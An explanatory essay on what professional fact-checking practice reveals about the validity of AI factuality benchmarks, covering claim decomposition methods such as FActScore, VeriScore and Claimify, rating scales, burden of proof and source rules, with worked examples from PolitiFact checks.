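# What professional fact-checking reveals about the validity of AI factuality benchmarks

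## How journalists check facts and how AI benchmarks measure factuality

Fact-checking means testing a statement against evidence to find out whether it is true. Journalists have done it as a specialised job for about a century. A factuality benchmark is a standard test for checking AI in a similar way. Researchers give a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) a fixed set of tasks, compare its answers with evidence, and report how often it was wrong. They often publish the result as a hallucination rate, where a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

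Journalistic fact-checking and AI factuality benchmarks follow much the same procedure. Someone picks out a claim, meaning a statement that can be checked against evidence, then looks for the evidence and gives a verdict such as "half true" or "supported". Journalists have had longer to learn where this procedure goes wrong, and researchers have studied them at work.

### Checking before publication and after it

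Graves and Amazeen (2019), in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*, distinguish internal fact-checking, which a publication does on its own stories before publishing them, from external fact-checking, which judges statements that are already public.

Internal checking is the older job. *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first dedicated departments in the 1920s, and other American magazines gradually copied them. By one estimate, the big newsweeklies of the 1980s employed a checker for every three or four correspondents. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) describes the magazine model. The checker has had no part in reporting or editing the story, because a writer who has spent months on it may trust a source too much. The checker goes through the text line by line and compares each claim with the writer's source material,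 including quotes, statistics, analogies and images. Sometimes the checker interviews people in the story again or looks for new sources.

This is slow and expensive, and most daily newspapers do without it. Their reporters are responsible for the facts, editors question anything that looks doubtful, and copy editors may check names and figures. Borel and colleagues found that even among outlets that cover science, only 34% gave the checking to designated fact-checkers. Another 15% gave it to copy editors, and the rest left it to some combination of writers and editors.

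A magazine fact-checker reviews every claim in a text, true or false, and can consult the writer. This improves the draft, but readers never see the errors the checker caught, so nobody outside the magazine can calculate an error rate from them.

External checkers publish their verdicts. Amateurs started Snopes, which looks into online rumours, in 1995. FactCheck.org followed in 2003, and PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column in 2007. Full Fact does similar work in Britain. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre that counts such projects, found 437 active on June 1, 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). They no longer include the *Post*'s column, which the paper dropped after its long-time author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025.

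According to Singer (2021) in *Border Patrol*, ordinary political reporters concentrate on accurately recording what a politician said, while fact-checkers at these outlets judge whether it was true. The fact-checkers around the world who answered Singer's questionnaire produced only about 16 checks a month on average, though just a few dozen people took part.

### One claim through a public fact-check

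On June 5, 2026, US Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote on X that electricity bills for people living near a large data center had risen over five years "by as much as 267%". PolitiFact published its check a week later, and *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026) describes nearly every step.

The first step was to choose the claim. PolitiFact's reporters look for statements that they can verify, that matter, and that others are likely to repeat. Warren's claim included a precise number, which she and other senators had used months earlier in a December 2025 letter to technology companies.

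The reporter then asked the speaker for evidence. PolitiFact requires its writers to do this, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, an archived comparison of three American outlets. Warren's office sent stories from CBS News and *Fortune* that gave the 267% as a rise in consumers' bills, and local reports of winter bills that had doubled or tripled. Speakers do not always answer. A month later, PolitiFact checked President Trump's remark that the AI industry needs more energy than the whole United States produces. The White House did not respond, and Jacobson (2026), in *Fact-check*, continued without a reply.

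The evidence in Warren's case came from a September 2025 Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which utilities pay to power producers. At some points on the grid near data centers, those prices rose 267% between April 2020 and April 2025. Households do not pay that price. Kenneth Gillingham, a Yale economist, told PolitiFact that wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a bill, about 30% to 50% of the total. According to federal data, residential electricity costs rose 42% on average over five years, but 94% in Washington, D.C., and 74% in Maryland. A Harvard specialist in electricity law added that Warren had a broader point, because utilities spread the costs that data centers cause across all their customers.

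Warren's number was real and the general point of the statement was right, but the number did not measure what Warren said it did. McCullough reported the verdict as "Mostly False", the fourth step down on PolitiFact's six-step scale. Many outlets use a similar scale, but FactCheck.org refuses to and explains its findings in prose.

At PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a rating, and a panel of at least three editors reads the article, debates it and decides. The researcher Lucas Graves sat in on 25 of these meetings for a 2013 dissertation. According to Ballotpedia's summary of his findings, two of three panelists had to agree, though they much preferred to be unanimous and usually were. Most meetings took 10 to 15 minutes, but a few took hours, and one panel could not reach a ruling until an indecisive member was replaced. The unanimous votes are weaker evidence of consistency than they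 seem, because editors who discuss a case before voting are not giving independent opinions.

After a fact-check is published, readers can examine its evidence and fact-checkers can correct it. McCullough's article ends with a list of 17 sources, including the dates of the emails, so that sceptical readers can check the same evidence. PolitiFact also has a public corrections policy, which Holan (2018) cites in *PolitiFact is not biased* as part of the answer to charges of partisanship. According to the scorecard on its *Corrections and Updates* page, PolitiFact's staff have corrected or updated 705 rated checks. Some corrections change the reasoning but not the conclusion. In September 2026, for example, Full Fact's *Corrections Log* recorded a mistake in a check of a video that appeared to show no plane hitting the World Trade Center. Full Fact had first suggested that the camera angle hid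 the plane, but in fact someone had edited the plane out.

### What the benchmarks test

AI researchers have built a great many factuality tests, and most of them belong to one of four families.

The simplest factuality benchmarks consist of short questions with one fixed answer. A question might ask what year FactCheck.org began, with 2003 as the stored answer. A current example is SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that Google DeepMind published in 2025 after cleaning up an earlier set from OpenAI. Each response counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last category matters because a model that declines to answer when its confidence is low will make fewer errors without answering more questions correctly.

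But people usually ask chatbots for explanations rather than answers to quiz questions, and an explanation may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Researchers therefore evaluate long answers by decomposition, which means splitting the text into separate claims and checking each by itself. Google DeepMind's LongFact (2024) is a collection of prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics. Google DeepMind published it with SAFE, an automated method for splitting the answers into claims and checking them with Google searches. OpenAI used LongFact's prompts in its 2025 tests of GPT-5.

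In other benchmarks, researchers give the model a document, ask for a summary or an answer drawn from it, and check only whether the document supports what the model wrote. FACTS Grounding, also from Google DeepMind, works this way. Such a test suits a law firm or a hospital that wants a model to stick to its files, but a claim the document supports can still be false. If the document were one of the news stories that Warren's office sent to PolitiFact, a model that repeated the 267% rise in household bills would pass.

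The remaining type of benchmark tests AI systems as fact-checkers. The system receives a claim and must find evidence and return a verdict. Researchers then compare this verdict with a gold label, the verdict that the benchmark treats as correct. AVeriTeC, which researchers at the University of Cambridge released in 2023, contains 4,568 real claims that fact-checkers at 50 organisations had investigated. It allows four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.

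AI benchmarks can be built from journalists' fact-checks, in which case flaws in the journalists' verdicts can carry over into the benchmark. Many fact-checking outlets tag their articles in a standard format that records the claim, the speaker, the date and the rating, and the Duke Reporters' Lab gathers these tags into a free dataset. By June 2024 it covered more than 240,000 claims, and Ryan reported then that some researchers who had downloaded it planned to use it to benchmark language models.

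### One AI answer through a benchmark

The long-answer tests come closest to what a fact-checker does, and Warren's subject will serve to show how they work. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot what has happened to electricity prices in the age of data centers. The chatbot replies that household electricity in the United States costs 42% more than it did five years ago, that the rise was 74% in Maryland and 73% in Maine, and that households near large data centers have seen their bills go up by as much as 267%. (The reply is invented. The figures all appear in McCullough's article.)

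A second language model splits the reply into atomic claims, each of which should contain a single proposition. The four claims here are about the country, Maryland, Maine and households near data centers. The model also has to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, "73% in Maine" needs a subject and a time period.

An automated grader, a language model that assigns verdicts in place of a person, then turns each claim into search queries and reads the results. The first three claims are easy to check because federal statistics support them. The verdict on the fourth depends on which page the search engine ranks highest. If the grader reads Bloomberg's analysis carefully, it will find that the 267% refers to wholesale prices and label the claim "not supported". If it reads the CBS News or *Fortune* version, it will find a respectable news organisation making the same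 statement and may well label the claim "supported".

A program then counts the unsupported claims. The same chatbot reply has a hallucination rate of 25% (one claim in four) with the Bloomberg page and zero with the other pages.

A hallucination rate also depends on what is counted. If a hundred replies each contain three true claims and one false one, 25% of the claims are false, but 100% of the replies contain a false claim. A company could announce either figure as "the hallucination rate", and a reader who doesn't know which unit was used can't tell a fairly good model from a poor one.

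PolitiFact's reporter had the same misleading stories, but he found the original analysis behind them and wrote to an economist to ask how wholesale prices affect household bills. Checking that one claim took days. A benchmark may need verdicts on tens of thousands of claims, so researchers automate the work, but an automated grader that only searches the web can't consult an expert.

### Reliability and validity

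Measurement theory helps sort out what can go wrong by distinguishing reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people say it measures.

A school that wants to know how well its pupils write could give them a spelling test. The test would be reliable, because any two teachers marking the same paper would arrive at the same score. But it would not be a valid test of writing, because a pupil can spell perfectly and write badly. Essays would be a much more valid test, but one teacher might give an essay five out of ten and another might give it eight. The school could improve agreement by telling teachers to count only spelling and punctuation, but then the marks would no longer show how well pupils write.

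Anyone who looks up the Bloomberg number Warren cited will get 267% every time, but that number does not measure household bills. Benchmark designers have to choose between consistent marking and resemblance to real use. Short questions with fixed answers are easy to mark consistently, but they resemble little of what people ask a chatbot to do. Long answers are more like real use, but marking them requires judgement about where one claim stops and the next begins, which evidence counts, and what to call a statement that is partly right.

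Fact-checkers have met all of these problems, and critics have accused them of inconsistency, of bias in what they choose to check, and of treating matters of interpretation as matters of fact. Some of these difficulties probably carry over to AI benchmarks, and others probably do not. Benchmark researchers can write their own questions and discard the vague ones, whereas a fact-checker has to assess what the politician actually said. Researchers can also have a grader judge the same claim a hundred times to see how often the verdict changes, which would be impractical in a newsroom. This measures the grader's consistency, but it does not reveal mistakes the grader makes every time.

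## What counts as one claim

The chatbot's answer about electricity prices had a hallucination rate of 25% because the software found four claims in it and judged one false. If the software had divided the same answer into eight claims and still judged one false, the rate would have been 12.5%. Anyone who reports errors as a share of claims therefore needs a rule for where one claim ends and the next begins. Journalists mostly work without such a rule because they rarely have to count claims.

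Magazine fact-checkers divide text into the smallest units. They mark every word or phrase that could be wrong, such as a name, an age or the "first" in "the first woman to lead the bank", and confirm each one separately. The number of claims in a sentence doesn't matter to them, since they correct whatever is wrong.

Public fact-checkers pick one statement from a speech or post and decide how to word the claim they will rate. Checking that claim may require answering several factual questions. In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) tried to reconstruct these questions for about 15,000 claims involving numbers or dates. They gave a language model each claim together with the fact-checker's published explanation, and asked which web searches someone would need to check the claim. The average was 6.76 searches per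 claim.

One of their examples is the claim that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on April 6, 2021. To check it, someone has to find out whether the rally took place, when Howrah voted, and how long before a vote campaigning must stop. The rally did take place, but Howrah voted on April 10 and the ban covers only the last 48 hours, so Modi broke no rule. That is several questions and one verdict. (The searches are a model's guess at how the journalists worked, since fact-checkers don't usually publish their search histories.)

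Benchmark software counts atomic claims and uses the total as a denominator, so the way it splits text affects the result.

### FActScore

Most of today's long-answer tests derive from a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023). They tested it on biographies, which are full of specific facts that Wikipedia usually covers. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI to write about each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages.

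A program first cut every biography into sentences. InstructGPT then broke each sentence into "atomic facts", which Min and colleagues define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators revised the lists. Next, freelancers with fact-checking experience compared each fact with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of a single biography is a simple fraction:

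score = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

A system's FActScore is its average score across the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 atomic facts each and scored 58.3%.

The method assumes that there is no dispute about whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every fact carries equal weight. A wrong nationality therefore lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong title for a minor film.

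"One piece of information" is also a loose definition. In one of the worked examples that Min and colleagues gave InstructGPT to imitate, a statement about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes five overlapping facts. The first is that Collins became an astronaut, and each of the others repeats the one before and adds a detail, until the last includes the year. Human annotators split the model's facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. The researchers still judged the model's lists close enough to human ones to use them unrevised in the automated version of the test.

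The score also depends on which facts are counted. Annotators marked a fact as irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the person or elaborated on something already found to be unsupported. These facts still count toward the total, so they lower the score just as false ones do. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant material from its search results. Its FActScore was 71.5%, but leaving out the irrelevant facts would raise it to about 85%, based on the published percentages.

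### One biography, three error rates

Suppose a chatbot writes the following biography:

> Michael Collins was an American astronaut and test pilot, born on October 31, 1930. He joined NASA's third group of astronauts in 1964. In 1969 he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11.

It contains one mistake, because Collins joined in 1963. The table shows three ways of splitting it.

| | One claim per sentence | Separate details, no overlap | Overlapping facts, as in FActScore's examples |
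|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Second sentence | 1 (false) | 1 (false) | 4 (1 false) |
| Third sentence | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total claims | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Error rate | 33% | 17% | 9% |

The finest split divides the second sentence into four facts: that Collins became an astronaut, that he joined the third group of astronauts, that he joined NASA's third group of astronauts, and that he joined NASA's third group of astronauts in 1964. Only the last is false. The text and the mistake are the same in every column, but the error rate in the first column is almost four times that in the last.

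Overlapping facts also make some mistakes count more than others. If the chatbot had given the right year but put Collins in NASA's second group, the middle column would still show one false claim out of six. In the right-hand column, three of the eleven facts would mention the second group, so the error rate would rise from 9% to 27%.

To handle overlapping facts, Min and colleagues told their annotators to judge each one only on what it added. If someone won an Academy Award in 2013 and the biography says it was a Grammy, the annotator should reject "won the Grammy" but accept "won the Grammy in 2013", because the year is right. People can follow this rule when they see the whole list of facts, but the automated version shows the grading model one fact at a time, so the model can't identify which part is new.

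A benchmark that splits every chatbot's answers into claims the same way can still rank the chatbots, at least roughly. But it makes little sense to compare its rates with those of a benchmark that splits answers more finely. Even within one benchmark, a chatbot can raise its score by adding easy details to its sentences.

### Leaving out opinions and putting back context

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* both to overlapping claims and to turning everything into a claim. They ran the extraction steps of SAFE, Google DeepMind's automated method, which uses FActScore's examples. SAFE extracted four claims from a text about Longwood House: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. It also extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" from other texts.

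VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with any details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. A language model reads one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "he" or "the company" with a name. It skips advice, fiction and subjective opinions. In text written by GPT-4, it found about two claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

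Three people then compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their 360 judgements. The setup somewhat favoured VeriScore. The instructions were to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce, and the comparison left out the SAFE step that removes irrelevant claims.

Keeping the details together brings back an older problem, which is that one wrong detail makes the whole claim false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, not counting the overseas departments. VeriScore treats this as one claim, so all of it is false if only the year is wrong. RefChecker, another extractor, splits it into three claims, including the awkward fragment that the population "excludes" the overseas departments.

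TriQua is a compromise that stores a core fact with its qualifiers but scores each part separately, so a wrong year makes one unit out of three incorrect. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain is small, and the human scores were based on FActScore's own atomic facts, which probably favours methods that score in smaller units.

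Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, goes through more steps than either. Both authors work at Microsoft. After a program has split an answer into sentences, a language model handles each sentence in three stages:

1. **Selection.** The model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. If it mixes fact and opinion, the model rewrites it without the opinion.
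2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for wording with more than one possible meaning. If readers who knew the question and the surrounding text would probably agree on the meaning, it rewrites the sentence more clearly. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into claims that make sense alone, and puts any context it has added in brackets. For a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

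The brackets are useful because they show a later reader which words the chatbot never wrote. Dropping ambiguous sentences also seems better than guessing, but it means that a chatbot that writes vaguely gives the checker less to check, so some of its mistakes may never be counted.

To test the filtering of opinions, Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators label whether each of 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers contained a factual claim. Even on this simple question, the annotators' agreement in the first round was only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.72 after they discussed their differences.

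SAFE extracted claims from more than 90% of the sentences that annotators judged to contain nothing factual. VeriScore almost never did this, but it missed about a third of the sentences that did contain a factual claim. Claimify found 94% of the factual sentences and correctly skipped 88% of the rest. The comparison used a single dataset and came from the paper that introduced one of the methods tested, so the exact margins should be treated with some caution.

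Context is harder to judge than opinion, because a claim can look complete and still lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith argues for government regulation. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or health care, and the grader would then call the claim false.

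They therefore tested whether missing context changes the verdict. For each claim, they had a language model write a second version with as much context as possible, then checked both versions with a Google search and an automated grader. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12% to 13% of those from VeriScore, SAFE and a fourth method called DnD. Some of these differences may come from noise in the search engine or the grader rather than the added context.

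Public fact-checkers have less trouble here, because their standard tags keep the speaker and the date next to the claim.

### Why extractors and people count differently

The number of claims found in the Copilot answers also depends heavily on the extractor. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, VeriScore extracted 7,420 claims, Claimify 12,406, SAFE 22,786 and DnD 27,717. All four used the same language model, so the differences come from the instructions and the steps around the model. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built on scientific peer reviews, reports a similar spread, with one extractor finding 739 claims in the reviews and another 2,464.

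Copying errors explain only a small part of this. For both VeriScore and Claimify, 99% of the extracted claims followed from the original text, yet Claimify produced two thirds more claims than VeriScore. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original, along with three claims the extractor had missed. Current models can evidently split a text without distorting it, but that doesn't settle how many claims it should be split into.

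A few designers cap the number of claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) allows at most four per sentence and ten per answer, so the maximum is the same for an answer of three sentences as for one of thirty. Its extractor must also copy claims exactly as the answer states them, even when they look wrong. This guards against a danger that Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics*. If a language model corrects a wrong birth date while splitting the text, the answer gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

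A better definition of "atomic" would not settle what counts as one claim, because the definitions conflict. Metropolitansky and Larson consider the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It splits naturally into one claim for each state, but one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They concluded that the search for atomic claims has no clear endpoint and left atomicity out of their evaluation.

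*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses grammar instead. Its software flags a claim for further splitting if, for example, the claim contains two clauses, each with its own subject and verb. A pair of nouns such as "Paris and Berlin" doesn't trigger a flag, so the sentence about the plastic bag ban would pass as a single claim. The rule is consistent, but it is hard to see why a reader who cares about factual errors should count California and New York together.

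People who follow the same written rules also split text differently. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) annotated 13 German administrative documents from a public-services website by hand, and two people independently annotated three of these. Seven language models annotated 800 documents using the same guidelines. Although the researchers rewrote the guidelines several times, agreement remained "highly variable" between people, between models, and between people and models.

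The annotators differed most in how finely they split sentences with "and" or "if", and in whether they repeated a condition in every claim it applied to. The researchers give the example "The dog was brown and very tall", which could be one fact or two. Only three documents were annotated twice, so this is weak evidence about how people split claims. Administrative rules also contain unusually many conditions, so biographies may well be easier to split. But the disagreement is consistent with the large differences between extractors, and it suggests that human annotators can't simply supply the correct number of claims.

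### Whether splitting produces better verdicts

Researchers split complicated claims to count the pieces, but also because the pieces may be easier to verify. When verification is the purpose, they combine the results into one verdict on the original claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) gives the usual argument for splitting, which is that short claims can be checked independently and errors are easier to pin down.

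Splitting claims has produced mixed results. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers, splitting improved performance by 31.6%, although some claims still received the wrong verdict because the software split them too finely or not finely enough. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and inconsistent effects for specialised checking models, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made verdicts on numerical claims worse, mainly because some sub-questions were about side issues and led the model off topic.

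Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that the evidence was the reason for these conflicting results. They took 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the passages in news articles that bore on it. A language model then judged whether each rumour was true or false as a whole. (The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives true and false claims equal weight.)

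The model scored 0.564 when claims were not split. When it received the sub-claims, their human labels and separate evidence for each sub-claim, the score rose to 0.627. When Akhter and colleagues instead repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim, the score was 0.587, a gain too small to rule out chance. So matching the evidence to the sub-claim helped. But the human labels also gave the model the correct answer for every sub-claim, which no real system would have. When the researchers removed the labels and kept the matched evidence, the score fell to 0.549, slightly worse than with no splitting.

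Splitting claims into sub-claims lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688 in a more realistic test on MMM-Fact, a larger collection of fact-checked claims. This test had neither human labels for the sub-claims nor matched evidence.

Splitting text too finely can also make verification less accurate. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared several splitters on six sets of AI-written text. For single sentences from PerplexityAI's biographies, a model following FActScore's instructions produced 10.8 sub-claims per sentence, and verification scored a macro-F1 of 65.7 out of 100. With VeriScore's instructions, the same model produced 2.5 sub-claims per sentence, and the score rose to 71.6.

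One likely reason is that these tests counted a sentence as supported only if all of its sub-claims were supported, so each extra sub-claim gave the grader another chance to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of true claims at random, an entirely true passage will be marked as supported 85% of the time when the software splits it into eight claims, but only 63% of the time when it splits it into 23.

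Splitting too little didn't work well either. Across all six sets, the method that split least (DyDecomp, with 1.7 sub-claims on average) scored 65.9. Magomere and colleagues trained their own splitter partly on whether the grader reached the right verdict, and it scored 71.8 with 8.1 sub-claims on average. However, DyDecomp used different language models, so the number of sub-claims can't fully explain the difference in scores. The best size for a claim may also depend on the grader, so a benchmark that changes its grader might need to change its splitter too.

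### Partial credit or a single verdict

Despite these difficulties, there is a good case for splitting long answers into atomic claims. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A strict grader would have to fail all of them, and would give the same zero to a biography with one wrong date as to one that was almost entirely made up. A "partly supported" label would avoid this, but people apply it inconsistently.

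Atomic verdicts also show where the mistakes are. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct its own biographies using Wikipedia passages. When they also gave it the human verdict on each atomic fact, its score for locating errors rose from 43.9 to 63.5 out of 100, and its score for replacing them with the right words rose from 16.8 to 28.3. They didn't test verdicts on whole sentences, which might also have helped but wouldn't have shown which word was wrong.

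Journalists also break a claim into parts, as the searches behind the Modi fact-check suggest, but they do it to investigate and then rate the statement as a whole. Software might split that claim into three: Modi addressed a rally in Howrah, the rally took place on April 6, and it broke election rules. Two of the three are true, so the claim would score 67%. The fact-checkers rejected it because its point was the accusation, and the rally's time and place mattered only as evidence for or against that.

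A biography with 35 facts often has no such central point, and in that case an average over the facts is a reasonable summary. But many answers people want from a chatbot do have one. If someone asks whether a rally broke the law, an answer that gets the law wrong is of little use, even if the date and town are right.

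## What a verdict says: rating scales, burden of proof and dates

After choosing a claim and examining the evidence, a checker has to state the result in a word or two. Newsrooms and benchmarks use different words to answer different questions.

The best-known newsroom scales are PolitiFact's six ratings and the "Pinocchios" of *The Washington Post*'s former Fact Checker column. The definitions below come from Adair's *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013) and the 2018 version of The Washington Post's *About The Fact Checker*.

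| PolitiFact | Meaning | *The Washington Post* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | Geppetto Checkmark | The whole truth |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | One Pinocchio | Some omissions and exaggerations, but no outright falsehoods |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context | Two Pinocchios | Significant omissions or exaggerations, perhaps with some factual error |
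| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | Three Pinocchios | Significant factual error or obvious contradictions |
| False | Not accurate | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | | |

The rows match only roughly. The *Post* compared one, two and three Pinocchios to "mostly true", "half true" and "mostly false", but PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told Poynter (2017) that one Pinocchio could equally mean "Half True".

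A statement can get a worse rating on either scale for reasons other than inaccuracy. "False" and "Pants on Fire" statements are equally inaccurate, but a "Pants on Fire" statement is also ridiculous. The *Post* could give three Pinocchios to a technically correct statement if it was misleading enough.

The *Post*'s rating also depended on how the speaker behaved. The column was harsher on prepared speeches than on live interviews, because a politician's staff had time to check a speech, and it was more lenient with people who admitted a mistake. Repeating a debunked figure could bring extra Pinocchios, according to Ballotpedia. Political Wire's *Bottomless Pinocchios* (2018) reported that in December 2018 the column added a "Bottomless Pinocchio" for claims that had already received three or four Pinocchios and that the speaker had made at least 20 times. These rules suit a column that holds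 politicians to account, but they mean the ratings partly describe the speaker, since repeating a claim doesn't make it more false.

PolitiFact's handling of a line from President Obama's 2012 State of the Union speech shows how much a rating can depend on a claim's implied message. Obama said that businesses had created more than three million jobs in 22 months, and nobody disputed that the numbers were right. In its first couple of years, PolitiFact would have rated such a claim "True". By 2012 it also checked whether the speaker was taking credit, since economists kept telling its reporters that one politician's policies have a fairly small effect on a large economy. Adair (2012) recalls in *Tuning the Truth-O-Meter* that the editors wavered between two ratings and wished for "5/8ths True". They chose "Half True", heard from readers, and changed it to "Mostly True" the next morning.

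### Labels that describe the evidence

Benchmark labels usually answer a narrower question, which is whether a given body of evidence backs the claim. A good example is JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark that Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, published in October 2026. It has four labels:

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the claim is correct.
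- **Refuted:** the evidence shows that it is incorrect.
- **Not enough information:** the claim states a fact, but the evidence doesn't settle it.
- **Unevaluable:** no evidence could settle it, as with "The government should be more transparent".

The last label also covers vague comparisons. "The government allocates a large budget to scholarships" is unevaluable, but it would be checkable if the chatbot gave a figure.

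None of these labels shows how serious or misleading an error is. Obama's sentence about jobs would be labeled supported. Warren's 267% would be labeled refuted, but so would a claim that bills rose 43% when they rose 42%.

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the different kinds of information in journalists' ratings separate. It contains 25,000 claims based on the work of 104 fact-checking organisations. Four language models read the fact-checkers' articles and scored each claim on up to four questions: whether any picture or video is authentic, whether the claim puts it in the right context, whether the text is true, and whether missing context makes it misleading. Each score runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means that there isn't enough information.

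The overall score is the lowest of the last three. A statement that is literally true but leaves out something crucial might get +1 for truth and −1 for context, and so −1 overall. The separate scores let users of the benchmark see which problem lowered the overall score, unlike a rating of "Half True" or "Three Pinocchios" alone.

### How Niwa and colleagues labelled 1,913 claims

JSFactCheckBench starts from 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. For each question, two models drawn at random from a pool of eleven each wrote an answer. The pool included several Japanese models as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old now. Another language model split the 170 answers into atomic claims. Removing duplicates and garbled claims left 1,913, or about 11 per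 answer.

For each claim, software ran one web search and kept up to ten pages. Three professional annotators independently worked through the pages in order, each stopping at the first page that settled the claim. Each annotator recorded a label, the page's address and the passage they relied on.

The annotation took 294 hours and cost about $7.50 per claim. Each annotator spent an average of three minutes on a claim, whereas PolitiFact's reporter spent days on Warren's claim. Three minutes may be enough to check the price of an ambulance, but it probably isn't enough to discover that a widely reported number doesn't measure what people think it does.

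The researchers then merged the three labels into one gold label. If the annotators split between "supported" and "refuted", they used the majority label. But either of those labels took precedence over "not enough information", even if only one annotator had chosen it, because it came with evidence. This rule is sensible when two annotators have overlooked a page that the third one found, but it also means that one person's misreading can become the gold label. These rules settled 98% of the labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

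As a check, two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. However, these annotators received the passages the original annotators had picked, so the check tested whether people read a passage the same way, but not whether they would have found the same passage.

### Who has to prove the claim

Journalists put the burden of proof on the speaker. PolitiFact expects people who make factual claims to have evidence for them. The *Post* had the same rule, but it applied a "reasonable person" standard and didn't demand complete proof. It could also mark a claim "Verdict Pending" if the issue was very complex or both sides had good arguments. PolitiFact's six ratings include nothing similar, so a politician who can't say where a number came from may get a poor rating even if nobody has shown the number is wrong.

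Benchmarks differ more in where they place the burden of proof. FActScore places it on the chatbot, lowering a biography's score for every fact that the annotators can't find in Wikipedia. NewsBench counts ambiguous claims as true. Niwa and colleagues keep "not enough information" as a separate label, so they don't have to count unresolved claims as true or false.

They make an exception for claims that something has not happened. One example is a claim that Japan's weather agency has made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. If none of the pages mentions such an announcement, annotators mark the claim as supported without citing any evidence.

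The rule works well enough for weather announcements, because an agency would publish them and newspapers would repeat them. It would be much less reliable for a claim that a company had held no private talks with a ministry. In such cases, a failed search of at most ten pages counts as proof. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the merging rule, which favours "supported" on the grounds that it comes with evidence.

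### Which sources count

Fact-checkers' rules about sources mostly concern people. PolitiFact uses only on-the-record sources, and FactCheck.org avoids anonymous ones. The *Post*'s column sometimes cited anonymous sources. According to Ballotpedia, its author, Glenn Kessler, also preferred not to consult subject experts and relied instead on decades of reporting experience.

A benchmark needs rules about websites. If annotators can use the whole web, the gold label may depend on whichever page they happened to find. Niwa and colleagues therefore drew up a list of 1,397 allowed domains before searching. It includes:

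- government bodies, universities, and registered companies and organisations;
- members of Japan's newspaper association;
- companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange;
- sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice in articles about politics, disasters, elections and other incidents.

They excluded blogs, and also two fact-checking sites whose articles might give away the verdict.

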